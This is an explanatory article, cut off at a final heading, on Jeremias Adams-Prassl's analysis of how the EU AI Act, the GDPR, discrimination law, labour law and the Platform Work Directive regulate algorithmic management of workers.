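# Jeremias Adams-Prassl on the EU AI Act and the regulation of AI at work

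## Algorithmic management and the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do the work of managers: hiring people, assigning their tasks, watching how they perform and sometimes dismissing them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for artificial intelligence in general, from medical devices to border control. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, argues that it does little for workers managed by software. The Act is modelled on product safety law, the kind that governs toys and lifts, and he thinks much of the protection for workers must come from data protection, discrimination and labour law. He wrote about this in his 2022 article "Regulating algorithms at work", when the Act was still a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

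### From gig work to the warehouse

Adams-Prassl, some of whose earlier work appeared under the name Prassl, has spent much of his career studying employers who are hard to identify. His doctoral research examined how corporations use legal structures to obscure who is in control, according to *The algorithmic boss*, a University of Oxford profile of him. He then turned to the gig economy, where people take single rides, deliveries or cleaning jobs through an app. *Humans as a Service* (2018), which came out of this research, treated Uber and Deliveroo as examples of a fairly old practice, in which employers try to pass off their workforce as self-employed, but argued that apps allowed a new degree of control over people.

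Prassl's *What if your boss was an algorithm?* (2019) extended that observation beyond the platforms. Most public debate about automation at the time was about job losses; Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that just under half of US employment was at high risk. Prassl thought the more immediate change would be to management, with software first assisting managers and eventually replacing them.

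The reasoning is largely economic. The "scientific management" of the early twentieth century tried to measure each worker's performance, and it failed partly because this was so expensive. Software brings the cost of monitoring one more worker close to zero, and a program written in California can monitor and sanction people anywhere in the world.

Platforms were the "early laboratory" of algorithmic management. Uber's customers rate their drivers, ostensibly to inform other customers, but the scores carry very little information because nearly all of them cluster at the top of the scale. Following the writer Tom Slee, Prassl read the ratings as a means of control. Uber also used methods that had much the same effect as orders without anyone giving one. For some time it locked drivers out for up to ten minutes if they repeatedly refused unprofitable rides, and when a driver tried to end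 a shift, the app displayed a message about high demand nearby.

By 2019 vendors were selling such tools to ordinary employers. Fama screened applicants' online presence. Humanyze, which grew out of research at MIT, sold a badge that recorded whether the wearer was moving or talking and how long colleagues spent together, but not what they said. Some of this monitoring could benefit staff. Bank of America learned from wearable sensors that people were more productive when they took breaks together, and performance improved by 23 per cent after the bank let everyone do so.

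This evidence of how far the practice had spread consists of examples and some sales material. Prassl conceded that one entrepreneur's vision of "people analytics" in every firm, large or small, had not yet come true. The pandemic then encouraged use of the technology. Adams-Prassl (2020), in *When Your Boss Comes Home*, described employers scrambling for ways to monitor staff who had left the office. More recently he has pointed to the surveillance and performance-tracking functions in everyday office software. The labour lawyers Atkinson and Collins also see employers using algorithmic systems for a growing range of tasks. These experts offer judgements rather than counts, but they agree that the practice is spreading.

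The EU's European Research Council has funded iManage, a larger project on the subject. Its guiding question, according to *Rethinking Employment Law for a world of Algorithmic Management*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, is how employment law can respond when automation has replaced workers' bosses rather than the workers themselves. The team has worked on discrimination and data protection law. According to the University of Oxford's *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers*, it also assisted legislators while they negotiated the Platform Work Directive, the EU's 2024 law on digital labour platforms. Adams-Prassl therefore writes about European regulation partly as someone who has helped to shape it.

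### A definition in two parts

The project's best-known product is *Regulating algorithmic management: A blueprint* (2023), in which Adams-Prassl and four co-authors propose eight measures. Its definition of algorithmic management has two parts, and meeting either one is enough to qualify.

One part is collecting or creating information to organise, monitor, supervise or evaluate work. The Humanyze badge falls under this part even if no manager ever acts on the data. The other part is using such information to make decisions about working conditions, whether the software decides or only helps a manager decide. Working conditions here include access to work, pay, safety, hours, promotion, discipline and dismissal. An example is scheduling software that pools data from many sources and then assigns "just-in-time" shifts.

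This definition is wide. The information need not identify anyone, so figures about a whole store count. The software only has to support a decision, so a manager who looks at a score and then makes up her own mind is still practising algorithmic management. The definition also doesn't require artificial intelligence, and a well-made spreadsheet could qualify. Atkinson and Collins use a narrower definition, which centres on managing a workforce remotely.

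### The warehouse in Baltimore

Adams-Prassl repeatedly cites a case in which, by his account, a group of workers at a major online retailer claimed that it had sacked them for trying to form a union. In its defence, the company argued that the local managers neither understood nor controlled the system that had fired the workers. In a blog post for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, he calls this "an extraordinary place to be" (IFOW, *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, 2023).

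A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for such disputes, of being dismissed for legally protected activity. In a September 2018 letter, later obtained by the technology site The Verge, Amazon's lawyer replied that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and generates warnings or terminations "without input from supervisors". Two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind within twelve months, trigger a termination notice. Over about a year, Amazon dismissed some 300 full-time workers at the site for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

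The press reports differ from the anecdote. They mention one complainant, not a group, and the NZ Herald reported that this person later withdrew the complaint, so the case never tested Amazon's account. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them. Amazon told reporters it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. The termination rule in the lawyer's letter is also simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, and it involves no machine learning. Even so, when Amazon was accused of acting from a bad motive, it chose to answer that a system had produced the dismissal without its supervisors.

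### Why this troubles labour law

In most legal systems, the protection of workers depends on control. Someone who works under another's direction is an employee and has rights. Whoever directs the work is the employer and, in return for that control, owes the employee corresponding duties. Courts treat individual managers' acts as the employer's own.

Employers have long tried to keep control over workers while avoiding the responsibility that comes with it. Some write contracts that label a driver self-employed, and others set up a subsidiary that employs the staff on paper. A judge can disregard these sham arrangements and look at who really gives the orders. Adams-Prassl argues that with software, nobody needs to draft a misleading document, because the technology is itself obscure. Control becomes more concentrated, since a system can watch everyone all the time, but it becomes harder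 to tell whether the employer, the software's designer or the supplier of contaminated training data is liable. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because the factors in its decisions keep changing as new data arrive, and a few days after a dismissal it may be impossible to reconstruct the reason.

The point about liability is easy to overstate. Nobody seems to have doubted that Amazon was the Baltimore worker's employer, and in an ordinary workplace the name on the contract usually settles who the employer is. The point about reasons is stronger. A claim of retaliation depends on why the employer acted, and the obvious way to find out is to question the manager who made the decision, which is impossible if no manager made it. Adams-Prassl adds an argument from British law, where courts read a term of "mutual trust and confidence" into every employment contract. He takes this to mean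 that businesses must exercise their management responsibilities, and in the IFOW post he sees serious trouble once these disappear "into the cloud".

### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 covered AI systems across the whole economy. Its main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass laws to keep its internal market working. Some member states were already considering their own rules. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the draft, the Commission warned that a patchwork of national laws would hamper trade and fail to protect fundamental rights.

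The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few outright, among them social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm. Companies could sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems met set requirements and had been checked. Everything else counted as low or minimal risk. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the draft, gives spam filters and video games as examples, and the Commission set no requirements for these. For some systems, whatever their risk level, the draft also required openness, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a faked video.

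A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device. Or it could appear in Annex III, a list of uses that mainly affect fundamental rights. Work is on that list. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) reproduces the entry, which covers two groups of systems:

- those for recruitment or selection, notably for advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests;
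- those for decisions on promotion and termination, for task allocation, and for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

The European Commission gave its reasons in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. It wrote that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, repeat historical patterns of discrimination and intrude on privacy. It mentioned platform workers as well as employees.

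The entry overlaps considerably with the Blueprint's later definition but covers only AI systems. The Commission defined these partly by a list of techniques that it could update. Whether a simple tally of warnings like the one in Baltimore would have counted as an AI system depended on how broadly one read the list.

### How product safety law works

For high-risk systems, the Commission used the New Legislative Framework, a method the EU already applied to machinery and toys. A program that ranks job applications can illustrate how it works.

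The legislator first states requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI, these covered data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the buyer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker of the ranking program would need training data that were relevant to and representative of the people the program would rank, and would have to design it so that a person could oversee it.

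Because the legal requirements are written in general terms, European standards bodies translate them into technical specifications, called harmonised standards, that engineers can follow. A company may comply in another way, but if it follows the standards, authorities presume that its product meets the law. Under the proposal, the Commission could issue common specifications itself where no harmonised standards existed or the existing ones were insufficient.

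The next requirement is a conformity assessment, a check before sale. An independent certifier, called a notified body, carries out this check for many physical products. The Commission proposed a lighter procedure for Annex III, with providers assessing their own systems in every case except remote biometric identification. It reasoned that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety but expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, so self-assessment made sense at least in an initial phase. In the public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with enforcement afterwards.

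Once the program has passed its assessment, its maker enters it in a public EU database and attaches the CE marking. The maker can then sell it throughout the Union, and member states may not create unjustified obstacles to its sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the program keeps learning after the sale, changes that the maker planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

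The last stage is market surveillance. The maker has to keep monitoring its product and report serious incidents, including malfunctions that breach fundamental rights obligations. National authorities can investigate and intervene when a system already on sale poses unexpected risks. The Commission did not insist on new bodies for this. It estimated that supervision would take between one and 25 full-time posts per member state.

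### Who is who when an employer buys software

If a supermarket chain buys the ranking program from a software company, the software company is the provider. It is responsible for the design, the documentation, the assessment and the CE marking, even if it hired someone else to write the code. The supermarket, under whose authority the system operates, is called the "user" in the 2021 proposal and the "deployer" in the adopted Act. It had far fewer duties under the proposal than the provider. It had to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system functions and keep records as appropriate. A company that builds its own software and puts it into service for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

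The applicants the program ranks have neither role. The European Commission wrote in the recital on employment that people in work-related relationships should "in principle not be considered users". It also made clear that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. A supermarket with a properly assessed and marked program would still have to comply with data protection law and every other rule that applied to its hiring.

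## What data protection, discrimination and labour law already do

In "Regulating algorithms at work" (2022), Adams-Prassl surveyed data protection law, discrimination law and the social acquis (the EU's accumulated employment and social legislation), looking for lessons that the drafters of the AI Act could use. He concluded that the different regimes have to fit together, and that the social partners (trade unions and employers' associations) should help to shape the key standards and monitor how they work in practice. These conclusions are in the article's abstract, which appears again in his policy brief *Regulating AI at Work* (June 2026); the detail comes from his later writing.

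Adams-Prassl starts from the view that existing law applies to new technology. He told the University of Oxford that the contrary idea is "a very convenient myth", and that lawyers can see where the real gaps are only after they apply the existing rules.

### Why employers can usually justify collecting data

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers information about identifiable people. An employer needs one of six legal bases to process it. In the 2023 Blueprint, Adams-Prassl and his co-authors single out two of these, consent and "legitimate interests", as allowing too much processing.

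Under the GDPR, consent has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A warehouse worker whose employer wants her to wear a tracker can hardly refuse if she fears for her job, and she probably doesn't know what the vendor's software will infer from her movements. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities said that workers are almost never free to give, refuse or withdraw consent. The GDPR still does not rule out consent at work, despite repeated efforts to exclude it.

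A well-advised employer will therefore rely on legitimate interests. The Blueprint objects that almost every system serves some legitimate interest, since every business has an interest in running smoothly. This is a little unfair to the GDPR, which requires the processing to be necessary and forbids it where the worker's rights override the employer's interest. But the employer weighs the two first, and a worker who disagrees has to complain afterwards. She also loses the right to take her data elsewhere in a usable form, because the GDPR does not grant it for data held on this basis.

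The GDPR also does little about software that doesn't work. A worker can have wrong data about her corrected, but it isn't clear that the employer must then reconsider the decision. And a tool that judges candidates from 30 seconds of video might use accurate data and still reveal nothing about who would do the job well. The Blueprint finds no clear duty on employers to check that a system can do what they bought it for.

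Workers have had more success with the right to obtain a copy of their data. When drivers asked Uber for theirs, the company refused, arguing that they wanted to pool the data and use it to negotiate over working conditions. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court held that the drivers' purpose did not affect Uber's duty to provide the data. The right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision is narrower because, on the usual reading, it applies only to fully automated decisions, though Austria's data protection authority interprets it more broadly.

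Scholars disagree about how useful the GDPR's impact assessments are. An employer must carry one out before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Aloisi, in *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, considers them a possibly underestimated resource, since they force an employer to describe and justify its system in advance, and workers can use the result in a later claim. The Blueprint is less hopeful. The employer need not publish the assessment and must seek workers' views only "where appropriate", a duty the Blueprint describes as very weak in practice. Both views could be right, since an assessment helps workers only if they can see it.

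### A unionisation score for every store

Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, used software to predict union activity in hundreds of its American stores and gave each a risk score. The GDPR did not apply there, but the Blueprint uses the example to consider what would happen if a European employer did the same.

If an employer tries to work out which of its staff belong to a union, the GDPR's strictest rules apply, because union membership is one of its special categories of data, along with health, religion and ethnic origin. If the employer tries to predict which employees might start organising next year, that special protection might not cover the prediction, because these people may not belong to a union yet. The ordinary rules on personal data would still apply.

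Finally, the employer scores whole stores using aggregated, anonymous figures, and closes the one with the highest risk. No individual is identifiable in the figures, so the GDPR doesn't apply to the decision, even though everyone in the store loses their job. It protects people whose personal data is used, but the harm here comes from data about other people, or about nobody in particular.

The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests. Store-level figures usually come from records about individuals, and the GDPR governs how the employer collects and anonymises those records. In a small store, a determined manager might still be able to identify individuals from the figures. National laws against anti-union dismissals may also apply, whatever form the data took. But to use these laws, workers would have to learn that the score existed, and the GDPR gives them no right to be told about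 anonymous statistics.

### Article 22 and the human decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recital that explains it gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

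If Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had been in Rotterdam, Article 22 of the GDPR would seem to forbid a dismissal that a system generated "without input from supervisors". Amazon would presumably reply that its managers could stop a warning. According to the data protection authorities' guidance, an employer cannot avoid the ban by fabricating human involvement, and the person who reviews the decision needs the authority and competence to change it. So a court would have to find out what the managers actually did. Amazon might also argue that automated dismissal was necessary for performing the employment contract. The Blueprint says that this would be hard to show, but that the exceptions leave the lawfulness of such dismissals ambiguous.

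Uber drivers tested this in the Dutch courts after the company deactivated their accounts. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's staff had intervened in the decisions and rejected most of the drivers' claims. Two years later the Court of Appeal found too little evidence of meaningful human involvement and ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

Decisions made in stages are harder still. A program might rank a thousand applicants, and a recruiter might then read the top applications carefully and glance at the bottom tenth. A human technically made every rejection, but the ranking probably determined the outcome for the people at the bottom.

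In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and passes the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a vendor that scores job applicants may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though someone at the employer signs the rejection letters.

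In his 2026 brief, Adams-Prassl interprets the *SCHUFA* judgment to mean that Article 22 still covers a decision if a human makes it but draws strongly on a score. That would be a considerable gain for workers. But a year earlier he had complained, understandably, that the judgment added to the confusion. The Court did not specify how strongly the human must draw on the score. Its ruling also concerns a score that one company sends to another, which leaves open what happens when an employer runs the software itself.

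### Should there be a general ban at all?

That complaint comes from a discussion paper that Adams-Prassl presented at New York University in March 2025, in which he asked whether the law should contain a general ban on automated decisions at all. Such a ban has to cover loans, healthcare, public services and employment, and he expects any rule that broad to be too vague, too detailed or both. Courts and authorities in different member states have contradicted each other on basic questions. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 22 is a prohibition that binds employers automatically or a right that each worker has to invoke.

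He also doubts that adding a human reliably improves a decision. Someone who has to review hundreds of recommendations a day gets tired and starts approving them without checking. Designers assume that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both, but they may well combine the weaknesses. The American scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

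Adams-Prassl would prefer separate rules for each context. The law could ban a few automated decisions outright, such as dismissal, and allow others with safeguards before and after the decision. A ban seems right for dismissal, where the harm is severe and there is usually an identifiable moment of decision. The proposal is less reassuring for job applicants. Article 22 at least covers those whom a program rejects automatically, but a ban limited to dismissals would leave them dependent on the other safeguards. Article 22 should probably stay until legislators have enacted those safeguards.

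The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with a more permissive scheme. Adams-Prassl told the University of Oxford that from January 2026 the country would no longer have "a general right to a human decision". Companies may take significant automated decisions on most legal bases, including legitimate interests, if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or union membership. British workers can therefore still object after a decision is made, but they have lost most of the protection that applied beforehand. The Act has no special rule for dismissal, so it is not the context-specific regulation that Adams-Prassl had in mind.

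### The Commission's plan to loosen the GDPR

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it presented as simplification. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a blog post on the consequences for workers, criticises most of the changes to the GDPR.

The new Article 22 would be worded as a permission, allowing companies to take automated decisions where one of the three existing exceptions applies. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it just as well. In the imaginary Rotterdam warehouse, this would weaken the obvious reply to Amazon's argument from necessity, which is that a manager could have decided. The worker would keep her right to human intervention afterwards.

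The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could. An employer might then send coded staff records to a software vendor, which could train its management tools on them without treating them as personal data. Another change would let AI developers keep sensitive data, including data on union membership, in their training sets if removing it took disproportionate effort. They would have to prevent the data from influencing the outputs or reaching outsiders. The blog post does welcome one amendment, a common EU list of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment.

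None of this was law by early December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026), which would remove one of the proposals most worrying for workers. The European Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) described a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. The existing GDPR still applies for now, but it may be weakened, which would make it less able to compensate for the AI Act's weaknesses.

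### When a biased program discriminates directly

Adams-Prassl is more optimistic about discrimination law. Under EU law, discrimination is direct when an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Most lawyers had assumed that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly, since programmers rarely tell a program to reject women. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the lawyer Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that the discrimination is sometimes direct.

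The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because the defences differ. A program that ranks job applicants might learn to mark down people with gaps in their employment history. Women take more career breaks, so they would score lower on average, but men with gaps would lose points too. This would be indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify by arguing that it needs people with recent experience and that the program is an appropriate and necessary way to find them.

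A hiring program might learn from past hiring to mark down graduates of an all-women's college. Even if the program is not given applicants' sex, everyone who loses points for this reason is a woman. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that European courts treat a rule against pregnant applicants as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy and sex are inseparable. By the same reasoning, marking down the college's graduates is also direct discrimination, which an employer generally cannot justify. Proving that the program predicts performance well, saves money or is less biased overall than the recruiters it replaced would not be a defence. Nor would a lack of bad intent, because direct discrimination in EU law does not require it. There are a few exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements, and the law is more lenient about differences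 of treatment by age.

It is unclear how many real systems this covers. A model may combine hundreds of weak signals, such as postcodes, hobbies and turns of phrase, none of which belongs exclusively to one group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Adams-Prassl co-wrote, proposed two tests. A court would ask whether the model's inputs can stand in for the protected characteristic, and then whether the model actually uses them that way. Answering either question requires access to the model, or at least to many of its results, which a rejected applicant doesn't have.

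The main weakness of discrimination law here is that claims are hard to prove. Someone who never hears back about a job doesn't know whether software rejected her, let alone how it treated other women. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, first published in 2020, that the prohibition of indirect discrimination is also not a clear-cut rule, so even with good evidence it can be hard to predict who will win.

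Aloisi recommends using data protection law to collect evidence for discrimination claims, which is a practical use of Adams-Prassl's lesson about coherence. Workers would request their data, find out what the employer's impact assessment contained, and use both to shift the burden of proof. Aloisi complains that lawyers tend to specialise in one field or the other and bring the claims separately.

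Discrimination law would have two limits even if every claimant had perfect evidence. It mostly operates after the harm, as Adams-Prassl acknowledges in the 2026 brief, and by then the employer has usually filled the job. It also covers only bias that follows a protected characteristic, so it does not reach a scheduling program that gives everyone equally bad shifts.

### What worker representatives can ask for

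Labour law is the natural place to look for protection against harms like these. Wolters Kluwer's blog post questions whether the GDPR or the AI Act, which both grew out of a concern for consumers, could ever have protected workers well, and concludes that only labour law can.

National law provides part of the protection. Most European countries restrict the grounds for dismissal and require employers to follow a procedure, which typically includes giving reasons and hearing the worker's reply. A dismissal that nobody can explain will often break these rules, whether or not it involved AI. Several countries, including Germany and France, also prohibit monitoring in places such as changing rooms. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) that states must protect employees' private lives against monitoring by their employers.

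The main EU instrument for giving workers a say is Directive 2002/14 on information and consultation. Each member state chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The employer must inform worker representatives about the state of the business. It must also consult them about likely developments in employment, particularly threats to jobs, and about decisions likely to bring substantial changes in the organisation of work or in contractual relations. Consultation means that the representatives receive the information in time to prepare, meet management and get a reasoned answer to their opinion. On substantial changes, the two sides are supposed to aim for an agreement, but the employer may go ahead without one. German co-determination is stronger, because some decisions need the works council's consent.

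The directive dates from 2002 and contains nothing specific about algorithms, so the duty to consult depends largely on the meaning of "substantial". A retailer that lets software allocate all warehouse tasks would probably have to consult. A company that switches on productivity tracking in office software it already owns could argue that the change isn't substantial, though the effects may still be large. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors cite a 2021 industry survey in which 88 per cent of 1,250 American employers had dismissed workers after introducing monitoring software. The survey doesn't establish that the software was the reason, but a works council would surely want to discuss such software before the employer introduces it.

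Consultation can also improve the system. BT, the British telecommunications company, involved its mobile engineers in designing a program to assign them repair jobs. According to the 2026 brief, BT got the savings it had hoped for, while the engineers kept some influence over their schedules and could still respond to unforeseen events in the field. This is one favourable example, and BT built the program itself, whereas most employers buy theirs from a vendor and their staff have no say in its design. The Blueprint argues that companies usually adapt such software before they use it, and that representatives can still influence which features are put into use. But under the directive, representatives negotiate only with their own employer. It gives them no representation with the vendor or in the bodies that write the AI Act's harmonised standards.

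## The 2023 blueprint and the Platform Work Directive

Adams-Prassl and his co-authors wrote the Blueprint specifically for the workplace. Its eight measures place most of the duties on the employer who uses the software and address two gaps in existing law.

One concerns privacy and information. Employers know more and more about each worker, but workers know little about what data their employer collects or how it uses them. This can affect pay, since an employer could use monitoring to work out which staff are most likely to leave and give only them a rise. It can also affect safety, since people who know that a metric determines their shifts may cut corners to improve it.

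The other gap is a loss of human agency. Managers who buy software from a vendor may be unable to control or even understand its decisions. Workers and their representatives lose influence too, because they have nobody on site to argue with.

### Four measures on data

The Blueprint first proposes outright bans. Employers could not monitor staff outside work, in private places such as bathrooms, or in private conversations, especially those with worker representatives. They also could not use any data to manipulate staff emotionally, to predict whether staff will exercise their legal rights, or to discourage them from doing so. The bans on these uses of data depend on the employer's purpose, so they would cover even an anonymous unionisation score for a whole store.

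The next measure narrows the legal grounds for algorithmic management. An employer could use it only if it was strictly necessary for the employment contract, required by another law, or needed to protect someone's vital interests. Consent and legitimate interests would no longer be enough. The system would also have to be capable of serving its purpose, and its risks to workers could not be out of proportion to the employer's aim.

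This is probably the most far-reaching of the eight measures, and its effect is hard to predict. Depending on how strict they are, courts might accept nearly all scheduling software as strictly necessary, or hardly any of it, since managers drew up rotas by hand for decades.

Adams-Prassl and his co-authors would also require employers to tell individuals about their systems at the application stage, when offering a contract, and at least once a year after that. People can't challenge a system they don't know exists. The notice could have eleven parts, including every input and its weight, the extent of human involvement, and the name of any outside supplier. It is also supposed to be concise, which seems impossible for a model with hundreds of variables. The authors acknowledge that the notice could overload people with information.

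Worker representatives would receive the same information about the systems. They could also obtain data on individual workers who consented, and bring legal claims on behalf of groups. Some errors are visible only in aggregate, such as a pay gap that emerges from many separate negotiations. An employer can also settle with one claimant and leave the system unchanged.

### Humans in, after, before and above the loop

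Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person has to take part in a machine's decision before it takes effect. The other four measures in the Blueprint place people at different points around this loop:

- **In the loop:** a human must be meaningfully involved in every dismissal.
- **After the loop:** workers can demand an explanation of a decision, contest it, discuss it with a competent person, and have it reviewed and corrected.
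- **Before the loop:** employers must inform and consult worker representatives when they develop, buy, configure or deploy a system, and when they change it in ways that affect working conditions.
- **Above the loop:** employers must assess the effects of their systems every year, with worker representatives, and publish the results.

Consultation can prevent harm, and is cheaper than repairing a system that is already running. Individual review corrects particular mistakes. The yearly assessment is meant to find patterns that no single complaint would reveal, and harms that legislators did not foresee.

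The 2023 blueprint proposes requiring a human in the loop only for dismissal. The authors consider dismissal uniquely harmful, and the law already requires employers to identify when it happens, for purposes such as notice and final pay. Article 22 of the GDPR, with its exceptions, also leaves doubt about whether a human must be involved in a dismissal. Extending the requirement to other decisions, they argue, would tempt managers to approve them without checking.

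### A warning based on a performance score

Adams-Prassl and his co-authors give the example of a worker who receives a formal warning because of an algorithmic performance score. Under their proposal, she could demand a written explanation of how the software calculated the score. Her options after that would depend on what had gone wrong.

The system might use the wrong criteria. For example, if it counts parcels per hour but ignores their weight, it penalises whoever handles the heavy ones. She could have the warning corrected, and the employer might have to stop using the system because it isn't fit for its purpose. Or the system might be sound but use incorrect data, perhaps because her scanner broke and the software recorded the time as idle. The employer would then have to correct the data and recalculate the result. Of these remedies, the GDPR clearly gives her only the correction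 of the data.

A score that is accurate but unfair is harder to challenge. She might have been slow because she stopped to help an injured colleague. She could explain this to someone with authority to change the decision, but that person would be obliged to change it only if the facts or reasons behind it were wrong or unlawful.

No human would have had to approve the warning. In a system like the one at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, enough such warnings lead to dismissal. If software issues them and a manager only signs the dismissal, the manager has little left to decide. For workers in such a system, the right to contest each warning could therefore matter more than the ban on automated dismissal.

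### How much of this the Platform Work Directive contains

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) contains versions of most of these measures. Its main rules on algorithmic management are in Articles 7 to 11, and Article 13 adds consultation requirements.

| Measure in the Blueprint | Platform Work Directive | Main difference |
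|---|---|---|
| Banned monitoring | Article 7 bans processing data on emotions and private conversations, collecting data off duty, and predicting the exercise of fundamental rights | Covers only personal data, but also bans inferring traits such as health or migration status |
| Narrow legal bases and proportionality | No equivalent in Articles 7 to 11 | Missing |
| Notice to individuals | Article 9 requires written information by the first working day, before relevant changes and on request | Main parameters instead of every input |
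| Data for representatives | Article 9 gives them detailed information about systems | No right to individual workers' data |
| No automated dismissal | Article 10 requires a human to take decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract | Broader than the Blueprint |
| Explanation, review and correction | Article 11 grants an explanation, and a reply to a request for review within two weeks | Correction only if the decision infringes someone's rights |
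| Consultation | Article 13 covers new systems and substantial changes | Smaller changes fall outside it |
| Yearly impact assessment | Articles 8 and 10 require a data protection assessment and an evaluation at least every two years | Less frequent, with no duty to publish |

The missing legal bases are the largest loss. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have barred platforms from processing personal data unless this was "intrinsically connected to and strictly necessary for" the contract. The final Article 7 instead lists banned practices. According to Adams-Prassl's 2026 brief, recital 39 still rules out consent, but a platform can presumably keep relying on its legitimate interests for any processing the list doesn't ban.

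In a few places the Directive goes further than the Blueprint. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. The staff who oversee the software need the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. The rule on human decisions could also cover minor sanctions such as Uber's former ten-minute lockouts, which look like a restriction of an account. But a human who has to approve thousands of these lockouts may end up approving them automatically, which the Blueprint was meant to prevent.

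A courier who received a warning based on a performance score would be better off under the Directive than under the GDPR alone. She could get an explanation even if a manager had signed the warning, talk to a competent contact person and ask for a review. But if the score was merely a bad measure of her work, the Blueprint would protect her better, because the Directive requires the platform to correct only decisions that infringe her rights.

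### Who is left out

The Directive covers only digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise paid work that customers request remotely, for example through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Directive does not protect employees in ordinary warehouses, shops or offices. A self-employed courier therefore has the right to a human decision before a platform closes her account, while the employee who packed the parcel has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

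Self-employed people do not get all of the Directive's protections. Only representatives of workers with employee status have consultation rights. Article 11 also excludes anyone who counts as a business user under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, so some self-employed people cannot use it to demand an explanation or a review.

### Did the Oxford team influence the Directive?

In February 2025 Adams-Prassl wrote that the Directive had enacted several elements of the Blueprint. The University of Oxford credits his team with assisting legislators during the negotiations. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because some of the Blueprint's ideas clearly came from the Commission's proposal for the Directive. The Commission published that proposal in December 2021, before the Blueprint appeared, and the Blueprint often cites it as a model.

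The university quotes one outsider, Justin Nogarede of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. He praises the team for helping his office bring policymakers and practitioners together, but does not mention the wording of the law. The team may well have influenced that wording, but the evidence for this comes from Oxford.

### Four countries met the deadline

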